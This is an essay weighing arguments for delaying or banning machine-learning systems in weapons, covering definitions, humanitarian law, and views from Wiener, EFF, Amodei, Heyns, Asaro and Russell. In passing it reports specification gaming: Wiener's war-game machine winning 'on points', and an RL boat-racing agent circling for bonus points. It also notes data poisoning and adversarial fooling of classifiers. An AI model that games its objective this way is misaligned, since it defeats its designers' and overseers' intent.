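# Keeping immature AI out of weapons: the arguments for and against

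## What a learning machine in a weapon is

A learning system is software whose behaviour comes from training on data, or from trial and error, instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Armed forces use learning systems to steer drones, pick out vehicles in video and suggest targets to commanders, and some weapons use them to attack without waiting for a person. Scientists have argued since 1960 about whether machines that learn should have any part in decisions to kill. Campaigners, governments, the Red Cross and AI companies later joined the argument. People on all sides use the same few words for different devices.

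### Written rules and trained models

Suppose an army wants a missile that recognises tanks. A programmer could write a rule that classes an object as a tank if the infrared sensor shows it is six to eight metres long, hot at one end and moving slower than 70 kilometres an hour. Anyone who reads the rule can see that a lorry with a warm engine may satisfy it and that a parked tank with a cold engine will not. The programmer can change the result by editing a line of the code.

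The alternative is to train a program on many thousands of pictures, each with a label such as "tank", "lorry" or "tractor". The program treats a picture as a list of numbers, which it multiplies and adds through many layers to produce a score for each label. Millions of adjustable values, called weights, determine the scores. The scores are useless at first, but after each batch of pictures the training procedure compares them with the correct labels and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Engineers stop when errors are rare enough. They never write a rule saying that a tank has a turret, so they have to test the program to find out how it labels a tank under snow or a tractor towing a long pipe.

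People still set some of the rules by hand, such as how high the program's score for "tank" must be before the missile acts on it. Raising this threshold makes the missile less likely to attack a tractor by mistake but more likely to let a tank go by.

The tank recogniser is an image classifier, a kind of program that needs many labelled images to learn from. ImageNet, a collection that researchers use to train classifiers, held over 14 million images in 20,000 categories, according to *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2018 primer for diplomats from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). Reinforcement learning doesn't need labels. The program takes an action, then adjusts itself according to whether the action brought it closer to a goal. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess and Go this way by playing against itself. Engineers can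 also train a flight controller by reinforcement learning in a simulator, where crashes do no damage.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from text to predict the next word, and further training makes them follow instructions. They can summarise intelligence reports or draft plans, but their place inside a weapon is doubtful. In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (Council on Foreign Relations, October 2026), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on defence policy at the Pentagon, wrote that software aboard a weapon needs narrow, well-bounded functions. They think it is not yet clear what a language model would add there, while its breadth would greatly increase the testing required.

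Most learning systems stop learning before anyone uses them, because engineers freeze the weights when training ends. The resulting fixed model takes far less computing to run than to train. According to UNIDIR, AlphaZero needed 5,000 specialised chips to generate practice games and 64 more to train on them, but only four to play. A small drone can therefore carry a model that took a data centre to train. A system that goes on learning in the field keeps changing its weights, so by the time it fires, the weapon may differ from the one its makers tested and its operator switched on. An army can also retrain a model between missions and load the new version. Each version is then a fixed model that can be tested before use, but in practice it may not be.

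### The kill chain

The kill chain is the military term for the steps of finding, identifying, choosing and attacking a target, then assessing the result. For example, a drone's camera finds an object moving along a road, and a person or a machine identifies it as a tank. A commander decides to fire a missile at this tank rather than the one behind it. After the missile hits, a second look at the road shows whether the tank is out of action and what else the blast reached.

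Learned software can sit at any of these points. It can steer the drone by matching the terrain below to a map when an enemy jams satellite navigation. It can recognise the tank. It can combine reports from many sensors and recommend which of forty vehicles to strike first. U.S. Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, has used one such program, the Maven Smart System, in combat. The software can also decide to fire, which means that a score above the threshold releases the weapon without a person's approval. A steering error usually means the army loses a drone. A person may notice an error in recognition or recommendation before the weapon fires, but has no chance to do so when the software itself decides to fire.

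### Autonomy without learning, and learning without autonomy

Weapons could attack on their own long before they used machine learning. *Why we should limit the autonomy of AI-enabled weapons* (Fleming, 2025), an interview with the law professor Nehal Bhuta, gives the example of the Mark 24, an American torpedo that Allied forces first used against German submarines in 1943. It used microphones to steer towards the sound of its target. Since the 1980s the US Navy has had ship-defence guns that detect an incoming missile and shoot at it faster than any sailor could react. The army's Patriot air-defence system dates from the same decade. Weapons of this generation generally run on simple rules about signals, speed and direction, like those the programmer wrote for the tank.

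Automatic target recommendation is even older than the ship-defence guns. CNAS (2021), a Washington research group, describes how SAGE, the American air-defence network of the late 1950s, turned radar reports into tracks and highlighted for its operators which defences could intercept them. The operators then gave the order. A modern recommendation program may have learned from millions of examples, but it can't fire a weapon either.

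Intelligence is the ability to find a good course of action, and autonomy is the freedom to carry it out. UNIDIR explains the difference with a chess grandmaster whose hands are tied, who knows the best move but cannot make it. People decide how much autonomy a machine gets. Some recent weapons combine intelligence and autonomy. According to Fleming, the drones that Ukraine sent deep into Russia in June 2025 used machine learning to select, identify and strike targets on preprogrammed instructions.

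### Where the line around autonomous weapons falls

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) similarly defines it as a weapon that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon that an operator can override still counts. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the directive drops "human" from the 2012 version's "human operator", but the change matters little because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

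In its 2021 position, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) applies the term to weapons that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". The ICRC puts more emphasis on how this happens. The strike is triggered when a sensor reading matches a "target profile", a general description such as the shape, heat signature and speed of a type of vehicle. The user therefore does not know which object the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where. Neither definition requires artificial intelligence, and they differ mainly in borderline cases.

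| Device | Pentagon | Red Cross |
|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Outside the directive | Autonomous, though rudimentary |
| Ship-defence gun with a supervisor who can stop it | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Munition that circles until it detects any tank of a given model | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Missile that homes on a tank an operator has picked | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Stand-alone program that recommends targets | Outside the directive | Outside the definition |

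Missiles that find their target only after launch are a harder case, between the circling munition and the homing missile. The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets, or a "specific target group", that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a group, but a model of tank does not. These missiles also count as semi-autonomous, provided that crews use tactics that maximize the chance that only the chosen targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. Yet a sensor match then determines which vehicle is hit, much as the Red Cross describes. Whether a person "selected" that vehicle depends on what the crew knew about the target area, which can't be determined by inspecting the missile. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the American definitions while keeping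 their basic design.

Another common scheme sorts weapons by whether a person is in the loop (the weapon needs a human act each time), on the loop (a person watches and can intervene) or out of it. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, classes a sentry gun that shoots at anything moving in an area as out of the loop because it selects and engages targets by itself, even though a commander can switch it off. The entry adds that the difference between on and out of the loop is generally one of degree. Horowitz and Kahn go further and would ask how autonomous a weapon is instead of whether it is autonomous. They attribute part of the 2026 rupture between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, to the difference between Anthropic's phrase "fully autonomous weapons" and the Pentagon's broader term.

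States have had the same trouble in Geneva, where they discuss autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In 2025 they argued at length over whether a definition should list "identify" beside "select and engage", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. An extra verb can narrow a definition, because a weapon must then perform one more function to fall within it. A group of government experts kept the word on 4 September 2026, when they agreed by consensus to characterise a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and components, "operating together", that can identify, select and engage a target with loss of life and without intervention by the person operating it.

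The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls the draft wording "workable and principled". Aurel Sari is less satisfied. He notes in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that an earlier draft referred to "functionally integrated" components, which left out equipment that a weapon could do without, such as a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The new phrase is looser, and when any of several networked sensors may supply the target, nobody can say in advance which of them belong to the weapon. The wording does not yet bind any state. The November conference that might have opened treaty negotiations ended without a mandate for them, as JURIST reported in *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

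### What the law already requires

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to these weapons whether or not they learn. Three of its duties matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions require commanders to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that keep civilian harm low, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

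These duties fall on people. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that a commander who cannot know which object will trigger a strike must judge, when activating the weapon, the legality of every strike it might make in the area and time allowed. This may be possible for a weapon that targets tanks in an empty desert. It is much harder when the target could be a bus that carried soldiers in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon, because the bus keeps the same shape when its legal status changes.

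Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Pentagon policy also requires legal reviews. Under Sari's reading of the Geneva text, even a sensor that might feed data to an autonomous weapon could need a review. If a model is fixed, a reviewer can at least examine the version that the army will use. The ICRC holds that a state must review a weapon again if learning alters how it selects or attacks targets. It also holds that a weapon that changes in unforeseeable ways after activation would probably be indiscriminate by nature, and so unlawful.

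### Three meanings of "early-stage"

People who call this technology immature may mean that the technique is poorly understood. Engineers can build an image classifier without being able to explain why it gave a certain picture a certain score, even though neural networks, the layered programs behind most classifiers, date back to the 1960s. "Immature" can also mean that a product has had little testing, as when a new drone has flown in sunshine but never in smoke, or that a system is still learning while in use.

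These conditions can occur separately. A missile seeker may pass thousands of trials although nobody can explain its scores, and a gun that runs on ten readable rules may reach the front without a single realistic trial. A simple program that adjusts its aim after each shot keeps learning in the field, but an engineer can follow every step. The remedies also differ. Poor understanding calls for research, thin testing calls for more trials, and an army can stop learning in the field immediately by freezing the model. When Bhuta tells Fleming that "immature technology" leaves open whether autonomous weapons will misidentify too many targets, he could mean that the technology is poorly understood or that it has had too little testing. A long series of trials would settle only the second problem.

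Some scientists and AI companies advise armed forces to keep learning systems away from decisions to kill until the systems are reliable. Many campaigners believe no machine should ever make such a decision, however reliable it becomes. Others, including many defence officials, want armed forces to field learning systems now, subject to testing and human judgment.

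## The case for waiting until the technology is reliable

People who hold this view do not object in principle to weapons that choose their own targets. They disagree with one another about what would make such a weapon trustworthy enough to use, and about how much of the kill chain should exclude learning systems until then.

### Winning on points

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, gave an early version of the argument in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959. *Science* printed it the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Wiener described programs that played checkers. A simple program rated each possible move by adding up factors such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move, each multiplied by a fixed weight. A learning program also worked out between games which weights would have fitted its wins better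 than its losses, and used those in later games. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat its programmer with tactics the programmer had not foreseen.

Wiener thought it quite likely that armed forces would use learning machines to decide when to press the button in a "push-button war". The machines could not learn from real wars of this kind, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity first. They would have to learn from war games, as officers do, and a war game needs rules for deciding who has won. Wiener warned that if the rules leave out something the country cares about, the machine may win "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifice everything else, including the country. For example, if the game awards ten points for each enemy missile destroyed and deducts one for each friendly city lost, a machine can score well by trading cities for missiles.

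Nothing malfunctions in this story, so a low error rate in the war game would not have reassured Wiener. He also worried about speed. A driver must notice a wall in time to stop the car, but people may not understand what a fast machine is doing until it has finished. He therefore said that anyone who starts a machine they cannot interrupt should be "quite sure" that its purpose is the one they really want, but he did not explain how they could become sure.

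Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had written a famous checkers program, replied in *Science* in September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* includes his statement that a machine "is not a genie". He wrote that it has no will and, apart from rare malfunctions, outputs nothing that people have not put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 newspaper page on which IBM's experts assure readers that electronic brains are no threat.

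Samuel answered Wiener's fear that machines will come to rule people, which Wiener expressed by comparing the machine to a clever slave who dominates a duller master. But Samuel had no answer to the war game, because a machine that does only what its programmers specify will still follow a badly chosen scoring rule. Two decades later, in comments he drafted for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified". He pointed to the good that computers had done, mostly in handling information, which has little bearing on a machine that launches missiles.

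### As good as the typical soldier

Almost fifty years after Wiener's lecture, the US Navy's Office of Naval Research paid three scholars at California Polytechnic State University to study the risks of robots that fire without a person's approval. Cal Poly (2009) called the work preliminary when it released the report to the public. In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) hoped robots would behave better than people because robots do not panic or take revenge. In an Army survey they cited, about a tenth of American soldiers and marines in Iraq admitted to mistreating a civilian unnecessarily.

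Lin and colleagues also saw a reason for delay in what they called the "first-generation problem". Nobody knows exactly which mistakes a new kind of robot will make until it has made them. Software companies can fix such mistakes with a patch, but an armed robot may kill someone before its makers know that anything needs fixing. In October 2007 a semi-autonomous cannon malfunctioned in South Africa and killed nine of the army's own soldiers. Lin and colleagues also thought that deadlines set by Congress might encourage haste. A third of the military's deep-strike aircraft had to be unmanned by 2010, and a third of its ground combat vehicles by 2015.

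Lin and colleagues wanted the decision that the risk had become acceptable to rest on objective evidence and expert testimony, not on the judgement of individual soldiers, because civilians bear the risk without having chosen it. To gather the evidence before anyone was harmed, they proposed long trials that would begin in places without people, become harder in stages, and leave any contact with civilians until the end. An army could field the robot once the trials indicated that its mistakes were on average no worse than those of the typical human soldier. The army might start in "kill boxes", areas of heavy fighting that civilians have presumably fled, or with robots that carry only non-lethal weapons. Lin and colleagues saw no need to halt research. They also expected that keeping a person in the loop would soon make robots much less effective in battle, so the waiting period they proposed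 could end in full autonomy.

Few advocates of waiting have proposed so definite a test, but two forces with the same average could have very different worst days. Ten thousand soldiers make many different mistakes, whereas ten thousand robots with the same software may all make the same one at once. Lin and colleagues also conceded that trials can hardly certify a robot as free of errors, because a battlefield is less orderly than a test site and the software may run to millions of lines. They even allowed that it might take the first deaths to measure the risk.

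### Outside the kill chain

In June 2018 Google announced that it would stop working on Project Maven, which supplied AI to the American military drone programme, when its contract ended. Thousands of its employees had protested and some had resigned. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American group that defends civil liberties online, responded with a white paper addressed mainly to the defence community. The EFF reasoned that governments could build such systems without Google, so the armed forces themselves needed to understand the risks.

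EFF advised militaries to keep machine learning away from target selection, fire control and most command, control and intelligence roles "in the near future, and perhaps beyond that too". It named four dangers, and for each it described something that would have to change before militaries used machine learning in those roles.

| Danger, as EFF named it | What might happen | What would have to change |
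|---|---|---|
| "Machine Learning Systems Can Be Easily Fooled or Subverted" | An enemy marks an object so that a classifier mistakes it for something else, or corrupts the training data | Researchers find robust defences against such attacks, and against errors on unfamiliar objects |
| "AI Systems Are Vulnerable to Hacking" | An intruder who seizes one drone can seize every drone that runs the same code | Defenders of computer systems gain the upper hand over attackers |
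| "Reinforcement Learning Systems Have Unpredictable Dynamics" | A program earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted | Researchers make major breakthroughs in robustness and predictability |
| "Automation of Escalation Pathways" | Rival automated forces react to each other and start a war by accident | Rival powers agree on what each may automate |

Reinforcement learning poses the same danger as Wiener's war game. EFF described a program, trained by OpenAI researchers on a boat-racing game, that drove in circles collecting bonus points and never finished the course. EFF was judging the systems of 2018, so its verdict may not apply to those of 2026. But two of its conditions, security and agreements, have little to do with the quality of the model. Security depends largely on the computers and networks around the model, and agreements depend on diplomats, so both conditions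 could remain unmet even if a classifier never made a mistake.

Besides autonomous weapons, EFF warned against software that leaves people in charge but shapes their choices through its recommendations, which would include many of the programs that suggest targets to commanders. It saw "huge opportunities" for armed forces to use learning systems elsewhere, to manage logistics, design equipment, diagnose faults, help mechanics with maintenance and defend computer networks. EFF had a practical reason as well as a moral one for suggesting these uses. Companies, universities and non-profit laboratories did most AI research, largely for civilian purposes, and the military could benefit openly from that research in these areas.

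EFF also wanted armed forces to fund research on predictability and publish the results, even where rivals would read them. It argued that the United States would be worse off in peacetime if Russian autonomous weapons reacted unpredictably to a situation missing from their training data. It also asked for more spending on defensive cybersecurity and for rival military staffs to talk while their weapons were still being designed, arguing that operating procedures added later could not prevent two automated systems from triggering each other.

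EFF told armed forces to avoid machine learning wherever an enemy can influence its inputs, but its list of safer uses includes programs that look for intruders in a network, which examine data that the intruders have chosen. The case for allowing these programs has to rest on the consequences of a mistake, since a missed intruder can do serious harm but the programs do not themselves kill anyone.

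### Closer to the trigger

By 2024 several countries had fielded weapons that used machine learning for targeting. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) thought that the time for discussing a full ban was passing. For the sake of argument, they assumed that autonomous weapons would comply with basic military ethics and harm no more civilians than conventional war does. They still wanted limits, because a government that risks fewer of its own soldiers may find it easier to start a war. They argued that this effect grows as the weapons improve, so better machine learning cannot remove it.

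The following year, the group turned to reliability, with a co-author from the US Army War College. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) proposed extra oversight for any military system that meets two criteria. First, machine learning must be necessary to the system and bring specific risks, such as misidentifying targets or working badly in unfamiliar surroundings. Second, it must contribute to decisions about lethal force, even if only by giving advice. As with EFF, having a human approve those decisions does not exempt a system. The paper would allow most of these systems to enter service after proper validation, but would permanently forbid AI to control the launch of nuclear weapons or to command human soldiers.

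In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), Mary Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, expects AI-enabled weapons to share the reliability problems of self-driving cars, including poor planning, poor handling of uncertainty and faults that stay hidden in ordinary use. Experience with the cars suggests to her that only real-world tests reveal such faults, and that armed forces relying on simulation alone could miss catastrophic ones. Her view conflicts with that of Lin and colleagues, who put much of their trust in simulation. Cummings calls on governments to build physical test ranges and agree on standard methods of evaluation. She considers generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, "highly unsuitable" for weapons, but she prefers strict testing to an outright ban because AI has so many civilian uses.

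Weapons are in some ways harder to make reliable than driverless cars. An enemy would study a weapon's software to find ways to make it fail, which other drivers rarely do to a car. Cars also operate in real conditions every day, while a weapon may go years before it is used in a war. But a military can confine a weapon to a stretch of empty sea, whereas a driverless taxi has to handle a whole city. The lesson from cars is therefore more useful for deciding how to test a particular weapon than for judging all weapons at once.

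On 26 February 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, raised reliability in the company's dispute with the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, over the permitted uses of its models. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he accepted that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but wrote that today's most capable AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. Anthropic had offered to work with the Department to improve reliability, but the Department had not accepted. Amodei added that without proper oversight nobody could rely on such weapons to show the critical judgement of trained troops, and that the necessary guardrails do not yet exist.

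Amodei published no error rates with this claim. Still, a model's maker is well placed to know its failures, and he risked losing government business by insisting on them. He objected to mass domestic surveillance, the other use he refused, on different grounds, calling it "incompatible with democratic values". Making the model more reliable would not resolve that objection, and might make the surveillance worse, but it would remove much of his case against autonomous weapons.

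He also accepted AI much further along the kill chain than EFF had. The Department was already using Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning, and EFF had wanted to keep machine learning out of most such work. Amodei called partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine "vital to the defense of democracy". In eight years the advice to wait had narrowed, at least in this prominent version, from most of the kill chain to fully autonomous weapons. This version also concerned the most capable AI systems, so it did not address small programs, such as one that recognises only one model of tank.

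### The shared argument

These authors would not all sign the same statement, but their reasoning has a common core:

1. Nobody can yet predict or limit the errors that today's learning systems will make in battle.
2. When a system helps to choose or attack a target, an error can kill people, and nobody can undo it.
3. The people who supervise the system will not dependably catch the error in time.
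4. Armed forces lose less by waiting than they would risk by going ahead.
5. Research and testing can eventually make a system reliable enough, and people can tell when they have done so.

Armed forces should therefore keep learning systems out of these decisions for now, use them elsewhere and pay for the research.

The premise that errors are unpredictable is too broad as a claim about all machine learning, because predictability depends on the system and where it is used. Telling a warship from open water, for example, is easier than telling a fighter from a farmer. The premise also leaves out Wiener's concern that a machine could make very few errors by its testers' count and still pursue the wrong goal.

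Few people dispute that a mistaken strike is irreversible, but the same is true of a misdirected shell or a frightened soldier's shot. The case for waiting therefore also requires a risk specific to software. EFF identifies one in shared code, since a single fault or intruder could affect every weapon in a fleet at once.

Advocates of waiting make different assumptions about how well human supervision works. EFF distrusted even human decisions that software had shaped. Amodei's limit makes sense only if a person at the end of the process adds real protection. His limit allows AI too close to the decision to fire if supervisors mostly accept what the screen shows them, while EFF's is stricter than necessary if they catch most errors.

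Advocates of waiting have the most trouble answering the objection that delay could cause deaths. If a robot already harms fewer civilians than soldiers do, each further month of testing leads to deaths it could have prevented, and Lin and colleagues thought such robots possible. Advocates can answer that nobody knows the robot is better until the tests are over, though this answer gets weaker with every trial the robot passes. Delay is also riskier if a rival does not wait. EFF replied that restraint can serve a great power's own interests, since an accidental war between automated forces would hurt both sides.

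The final premise, that tests can eventually establish reliability, separates waiting from prohibition. If no test could do so, the wait would never end. The first-generation problem gives some reason to think this is the case, since the most telling evidence comes from actual use. Staged trials and physical test ranges can approximate the conditions of war but not fully reproduce them. Anyone who favors waiting over prohibition therefore has to accept some remaining risk and say how much.

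### Who declares the technology reliable

The main weakness of this position is that most advocates have not said how reliability would be measured or who would judge it. Their advice to wait no longer applies once the technology is mature, and a general, a minister or a sales director can declare it mature. If an official then produces good test results, someone who has argued only from unreliability has little left to say. EFF wanted problems "robustly solved" and "significant breakthroughs" made, but it proposed no way to measure either. Amodei set no threshold and did not say who should assess the technology. In his dispute, the decision lay in practice with a seller who could refuse and a buyer who could go to another supplier, and both had an interest in the outcome.

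The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons requires a new review after substantial changes to a system, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues noted in 2025 that it does not define a "substantial" update to a model. It also does not specify how often to re-examine a model that keeps learning.

Advocates of waiting can fairly reply that a safety rule is still meaningful if it stops restricting something once that thing passes a test. Aviation authorities, for example, keep a new airliner out of service only until it passes its inspections. A rule of this kind needs a pass mark and an examiner, and advocates have separately proposed versions of each. Lin and colleagues suggested the typical soldier's record as the pass mark. In 2025 Simmons-Edler and colleagues proposed a voluntary consortium of states that would write the test and revise it as new failures came to light. Its standards would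 cover how a system behaves in its assigned tasks, how much its performance drops in unfamiliar surroundings, and failures that appear only after deployment. Each government would run the tests with its own staff, so it would not have to reveal how its weapons work.

If these proposals were combined and made stricter, they could replace a general declaration that the technology is mature with a permit for one version of one system, used against specified targets in specified surroundings. Retraining the model would cancel the permit. The system would have to meet the required standard on its worst days as well as on average. Whoever wanted to field the weapon would have to prove that it did, and the restriction would stay in force until then, regardless of what a minister announced.

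Governments would still be assessing their own weapons, and one that was losing a war would have a strong motive to be lenient. Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggested that the consortium might coordinate audits and verify compliance, but it could do so only in states that chose to join. An enemy would also keep changing its tactics, so a permit might be out of date within weeks. A permit for a single weapon could not satisfy EFF's condition about escalation, because escalation depends on how two armed forces react to each other. It also would not resolve the concerns that Simmons-Edler and colleagues raised in 2024, because they had assumed that the weapons would work.

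## The case for never letting a machine decide to kill

Many philosophers, lawyers and campaigners would forbid an autonomous weapon to choose which people to kill, even if it passed every trial that cautious engineers could devise. Some argue from human dignity, and some from the kind of judgment that the law of war requires. Others fear that cheap machines could let a few attackers kill large numbers of people. These arguments are independent, and each would rule out a different set of weapons.

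### Dignity

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer, investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations. In his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013), he asked whether it might be "inherently wrong" to let armed robots decide whom to kill, even if they could obey the law of war and saved lives on average. If so, he wrote, no degree of technical competence could justify using them. His question covered enemy soldiers as well as civilians, so even a robot that never harmed a civilian might be unacceptable.

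Heyns argued that a human being has to make the decision to kill and take responsibility for each death. A soldier who sees an enemy through a rifle sight may have the right to shoot and still decide not to. When an autonomous weapon fires because a score has crossed a threshold, nobody has considered the particular person it is shooting at. Human Rights Watch similarly objects that such machines would reduce people to data points and kill without being able to understand the value of a life. Heyns added that soldiers sometimes show more mercy than the rules require, which a robot built to meet only the minimum standard would never do.

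The point about mercy is the weaker one, because designers could make a robot more restrained than the law requires. Heyns accepted that a robot, which has no instinct for survival, could hold its fire until someone shot at it. The point about deliberation is also open to objection, because an artillery crew that fires at map coordinates doesn't consider the people there one by one. Heyns asked for deliberation only where it was feasible, and a commander chose to shell that place. But a commander also chooses where to send an autonomous weapon. The two cases differ in how much the commander knows about who will die, which is a matter of degree.

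Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology at The New School, had already answered Heyns's question. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), he distinguished between whether a machine could make these decisions acceptably well and whether it ought to make them at all. He argued that experiments might settle the first question but not the second, and compared killing in war with judging in court to show why. A program might reach fewer wrong verdicts than judges do, but defendants could no longer challenge a rule, or how it applied to them, before someone able to understand the challenge. He concluded that no level of performance would justify replacing the people who make such decisions with a machine.

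The comparison is flawed because an enemy soldier gets no hearing from a human attacker either. It better supports a duty on the attacker to think before killing than a right of the target to be heard. Asaro took that duty seriously enough to criticise some systems that keep a person in charge. In his view, an operator who has to approve a list of targets as it streams across a screen, with little time or information, may be no better than an automaton.

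### Legal judgment

Proportionality requires a commander to compare civilian harm with military advantage, which have no common unit. Destroying a bridge while a family is crossing it might be lawful when an armoured column is about to cross and unlawful once the column has taken another road, even though the bridge and the family look the same both times. According to Heyns, lawyers explain the rule with phrases such as "common sense", "good faith" and the "reasonable military commander". Engineers can train a classifier on pictures labelled "tank", but they would struggle to find an agreed set of past attacks labelled "excessive" and "not excessive".

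Telling fighters from civilians can be just as hard when the fighters wear no uniform. Asaro cited Red Cross guidance on when civilians lose their protection by taking a direct part in the fighting. Their act must be likely to cause military harm, or death or destruction among protected people and objects. It must cause that harm directly, in one step, and be designed to help one side and hurt the other. A shopkeeper who shoots at soldiers to stop them murdering his family may not meet the last condition, because he is defending people against unlawful violence. If so, he is still a protected civilian, though on camera he might look much the same as a guerrilla.

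*Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, centres on arguments of this kind in calling for a ban. They can be read as claiming that machines judge context badly. That was a fair description of software in 2012, but software has since become much better at handling context. Read this way, the argument depends on machines' ability, and it would fail if they one day judged as well as officers.

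Asaro's version of the argument does not depend on how capable machines are. He argued that the law of war gives combatants a duty to consider the human lives their actions may take, not a calculation to perform, and that only a person can carry out a duty. Heyns made a similar point, citing a Hague Convention rule that combatants must have a person in command of them. In *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, the law professor Mary Ellen O'Connell argues that states may not reinterpret such principles just because they slow the race for new weapons, since the principles derive from fundamental moral ones.

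A defender of autonomous weapons can answer that the commander does consider the harm when launching the weapon. Asaro wants a human to decide on every use of force, but he calls this requirement "implicit" in existing law, which is partly why he wants a treaty to spell it out. Heyns thought that robots might satisfy the law in some settings, such as when returning fire on a traditional battlefield, and fail in others, such as where they must tell a fighter in plain clothes from a civilian carrying a large piece of metal. The legal argument is therefore strong against machines that hunt people in a town but weak against a ship's gun that shoots down missiles.

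### Scale

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that moral arguments alone would move the governments that mattered, since each distrusted the others' morals. He therefore appealed to their self-interest. As he recounts in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022), he told diplomats in Geneva in 2015 that software would make weapons far smaller and cheaper because they would no longer have to carry or be controlled by a person. A quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish could kill someone at close range with three grams of explosive, and a standard shipping container might hold a million such quadcopters.

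An army that wants to do twice as much harm with rifles needs twice as many soldiers to fire them, as Jones (2021) explains in *10 Reasons Why Autonomous Weapons Must be Stopped*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI. Autonomous drones remove the need for more soldiers, because one person can activate any number of them. If the law required a person to spend one minute on each target, one person would need almost two years without sleep to get through a million. Requiring even a brief human decision for each attack would therefore make a massacre much harder to carry out.

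Russell called such drones weapons of mass destruction and thought they might be worse than nuclear weapons in two respects. An attacker could program a swarm to kill all the males between 12 and 60 in a city, or everyone of one ethnic group, and leave the buildings intact. A conflict could also grow from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without passing any point as unmistakable as a nuclear explosion.

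A weapon does not need to be highly reliable for this purpose. Russell thought one that works 80 per cent of the time would satisfy military standards, and that an attacker worried about failure could send three. If each drone fails one time in five, and the failures are unrelated, all three fail less than one time in a hundred (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). Drones that run the same software may well fail together, so the chance of all three failing could be higher. But someone who wants to kill a crowd can tolerate many misses.

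Russell presented the container of drones as speculation. He did not estimate how well nets, jamming or bad weather would protect a city, and an attacker would still have to charge and transport the drones and release them close to their victims. His argument also applies mainly to small weapons aimed at people. In late 2019 he joined advocates and opponents of autonomous weapons at the physicist Max Tegmark's home in Boston, where they considered banning any such weapon below a minimum weight and explosive charge. The model was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams. Such a rule would prevent swarms and let the major powers keep their autonomous submarines and tanks.

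Russell thought this would be better than nothing but far from ideal. Manufacturers would keep pushing against the size limit, and governments would in effect have accepted that machines may decide whom to kill. He preferred a total ban, partly because he credited the success of the bans on chemical and biological weapons to their moral simplicity. So he too relied on a moral principle, if only because a simple rule is easier to keep.

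### From "not yet" to "never", 2012 to 2015

Calls for prohibition came before most of these arguments were well known. Asaro and three colleagues founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009 and asked governments to discuss banning armed autonomous machines. But Asaro recalled that early discussion concentrated on whether existing systems could meet the law's requirements. When Human Rights Watch wrote to Russell in February 2013 to ask for his support, it raised the possibility that robots would attack children playing with toy guns, which is as much an argument for a better classifier as for a permanent ban.

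In November 2012, Human Rights Watch called for a permanent ban on fully autonomous weapons in *Losing Humanity*, and within days of that the Pentagon issued the first public American policy on autonomy in weapons. The Harvard clinic's *The Need for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* described the policy as generally prohibiting these weapons for five to ten years, with loopholes. The policy was close to a delay, and part of the reasoning for a permanent ban would have supported a delay equally well.

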